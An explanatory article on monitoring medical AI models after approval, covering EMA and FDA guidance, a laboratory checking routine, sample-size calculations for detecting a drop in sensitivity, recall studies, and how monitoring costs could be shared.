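The European Medicines Agency wants companies to set thresholds for acceptable performance and plan how they would suspend a model. It suggests having people classify a regular sample of cases, or using test data from external quality control programmes. In its draft for drug companies, the FDA asks for performance measures, a monitoring frequency that depends on risk, and triggers for retesting, with manufacturing as its main example. A laboratory that runs the slide model could turn this advice into a routine:

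1. Before launch, record the usual spread of scores, the share of patients above the cut-off and the share of slides that the software rejects.
2. Rescan the same 50 reference slides every month.
3. Compare new patients' scores with the usual spread, overall and in each patient group.
4. Confirm a random sample of results with another test where one exists, including results below the cut-off.
5. Compare predicted with observed outcomes as they become known.
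6. Retest the model if a measure crosses its threshold, or if the scanner, stain, software, foundation model or standard treatment changes.
7. If the retest fails, stop issuing scores, switch to the fallback method, and review the reports issued since the last successful check.

The reference slides are cheap and can reveal small shifts. If repeated scans of one slide vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the average change over 50 slides has a standard error of √2 × 3/√50 = 0.6 points, so a shift of 2 points would be clear. But the slides are already stained, so the laboratory also needs to stain fresh sections from stored tissue to detect a change in its staining chemicals.

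Step 4 has to include patients whom the model didn't flag. If a laboratory uses a model to predict a mutation and sequences only the flagged tumours, it will learn how many flags are wrong but never find a mutation the model missed.

In step 7, a named person needs the authority to order suspension, because waiting for a committee could take weeks. A laboratory that runs 500 tests a year and checks the model monthly would have about 40 reports to review after a failure. Some of those patients may already have started the wrong drug.

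### When the outcome takes ten years

Predictions of ten-year metastasis risk for patients tested in 2026 can't be fully checked until 2036. Earlier outcomes provide limited evidence because they are rare. In the FDA's summary, only 0.9% of women in ArteraAI Breast's low-risk category developed metastases within five years. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, a monitoring programme would need to follow about 900 low-risk women for five years.

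Until then, the laboratory depends on indirect signs, such as the share of patients the model flags, which it can track without waiting for outcomes. If that share is normally 34%, about 160 new patients are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 25%. Such a change is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model is wrong. Artera's hormone therapy model, for example, flagged far fewer men in ASTuTE than in RTOG 9408, for reasons that are still unclear. Scores can also look normal while predictions go wrong. If a new drug halves the risk of metastasis, the tissue on the original slide is unchanged, so the model will keep predicting the old risk.

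The laboratory could therefore also review treatment guidelines once a year and check whether the patients whose data produced the model's risk figures still resemble the laboratory's current patients. A developer can help answer this sooner by running the frozen model on stored slides from more recent patients whose outcomes are already known.

### How many patients does it take to notice a decline?

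When the true answer is available quickly, as with a mutation, the main obstacle is the number of cases. Let p₀ be the original sensitivity and p₁ the lower one that the laboratory wants to detect. With a one-sided 5% test and 80% power, the number of confirmed positive cases is roughly:

n = (1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)²

For a fall in sensitivity from 95% to 90%, the number of patients with the mutation required is (0.359 + 0.252)²/0.05² ≈ 150. Among these 150, the model would miss seven or eight if its sensitivity were still 95% and 15 if it had fallen to 90%. If 10% of patients have the mutation, the laboratory has to confirm the result for about 1,500 patients to find 150 who have it.

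| Sensitivity falls from 95% to | Confirmed positive cases needed | Patients, at 10% prevalence | Time at 500 patients a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 45 | 450 | 11 months |
| 90% | 150 | 1,500 | 3 years |
| 92.5% | 540 | 5,400 | 11 years |

Ten such hospitals that pooled their results could detect the fall to 90% in under four months. Pooling works less well if the decline is limited to one hospital, for example because of a faulty scanner, since results from the other nine would dilute it. If sensitivity fell only in a group that makes up 5% of patients, even the pooled programme would need 30,000 patients, which would take six years.

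Checking a model more often creates more false alarms. If a hospital runs a separate test with a 5% false-alarm rate every quarter for three years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%, even if the model is fine. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but requires more patients to detect a real decline.

### Recalls and adverse event reports

Regulators also learn about failures from recalls and incident reports. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched all FDA-authorised AI devices with the agency's recall database in November 2024. According to MedTech Dive, 60 of 950 devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recall events, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors. Devices without clinical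 validation were more likely to be recalled.

The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm these numbers. But Ren and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar pattern among 903 devices. Companies had recalled 43 (4.8%), and recalls were more likely when information about supporting clinical studies was missing. Devices with reports of incorrect use had an estimated 3.3 times the hazard of recall, with a 95% interval from 0.97 to 10.71.

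Both studies support asking for clinical testing before sale, but neither shows that testing would have prevented the recalls, because companies that skip clinical studies may also be less careful about their software. A recall can be a sign of good monitoring, since a company that doesn't look for faults is less likely to find any. In the United States, recalls include corrections such as software fixes, so a recalled device doesn't necessarily leave the market. Most of these devices analyse radiology images, so the rates may not hold for genomic or tissue models.

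Reports of harm are even harder to interpret. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 adverse event reports about machine-learning devices, of which 16% described harm and 4% near misses. These figures don't give a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many patients the devices were used on or how many incidents went unreported. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* questions how well the FDA's reporting database captures problems specific to AI.

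The database only includes failures that someone notices, and failures of models that guide treatment can be hard to notice. A broken scanner is obvious, but when a model wrongly recommends drug A and the patient's cancer returns, the case looks like any other relapse, so the doctor has no reason to file a report. An absence of reports about such a model is therefore very weak evidence that it works.

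### Who should monitor, and who should pay?

Developers are well placed to monitor a model because they know it best and can combine data from every customer. *From Bench to Bedside* reports that the FDA discusses plans for monitoring after sale in its 2025 draft guidance for AI devices. But developers rarely receive patients' outcomes, and a company that finds a decline in its model's performance may lose sales. Hospitals have the outcomes, but they usually have too few patients, and many lack the staff for monitoring. Regulators could compel both to act, but the FDA has no routine access to the patient records.

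If confirming one result costs $300, checking 1,500 patients costs $450,000. That is a lot for one hospital, but ten hospitals sharing the cost would pay $45,000 each. Making hospitals pay also gives them a reason not to check the model. It seems fairest for the developer to pay and include the cost in the product's price, and for hospitals to supply the confirmed results. An independent body should hold the pooled data and apply thresholds agreed before launch, so that the developer doesn't decide whether its own model has failed. The external quality programmes that the European Medicines Agency mentions could do part of this work, since laboratories already use similar schemes for ordinary tests.

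In Optometry Times (2025), Tinglong Dai, who co-wrote the 2025 recall study, calls for either proper human studies before sale or "approvals that expire unless the evidence shows they actually work". An expiry date would give companies a strong reason to fund monitoring. It would suit a model that chooses drugs for advanced cancer, because three years might be enough to collect the evidence. A model that predicts ten-year risk would lose its approval before the outcomes of its first patients were known, unless the regulator accepted tests on stored slides instead.
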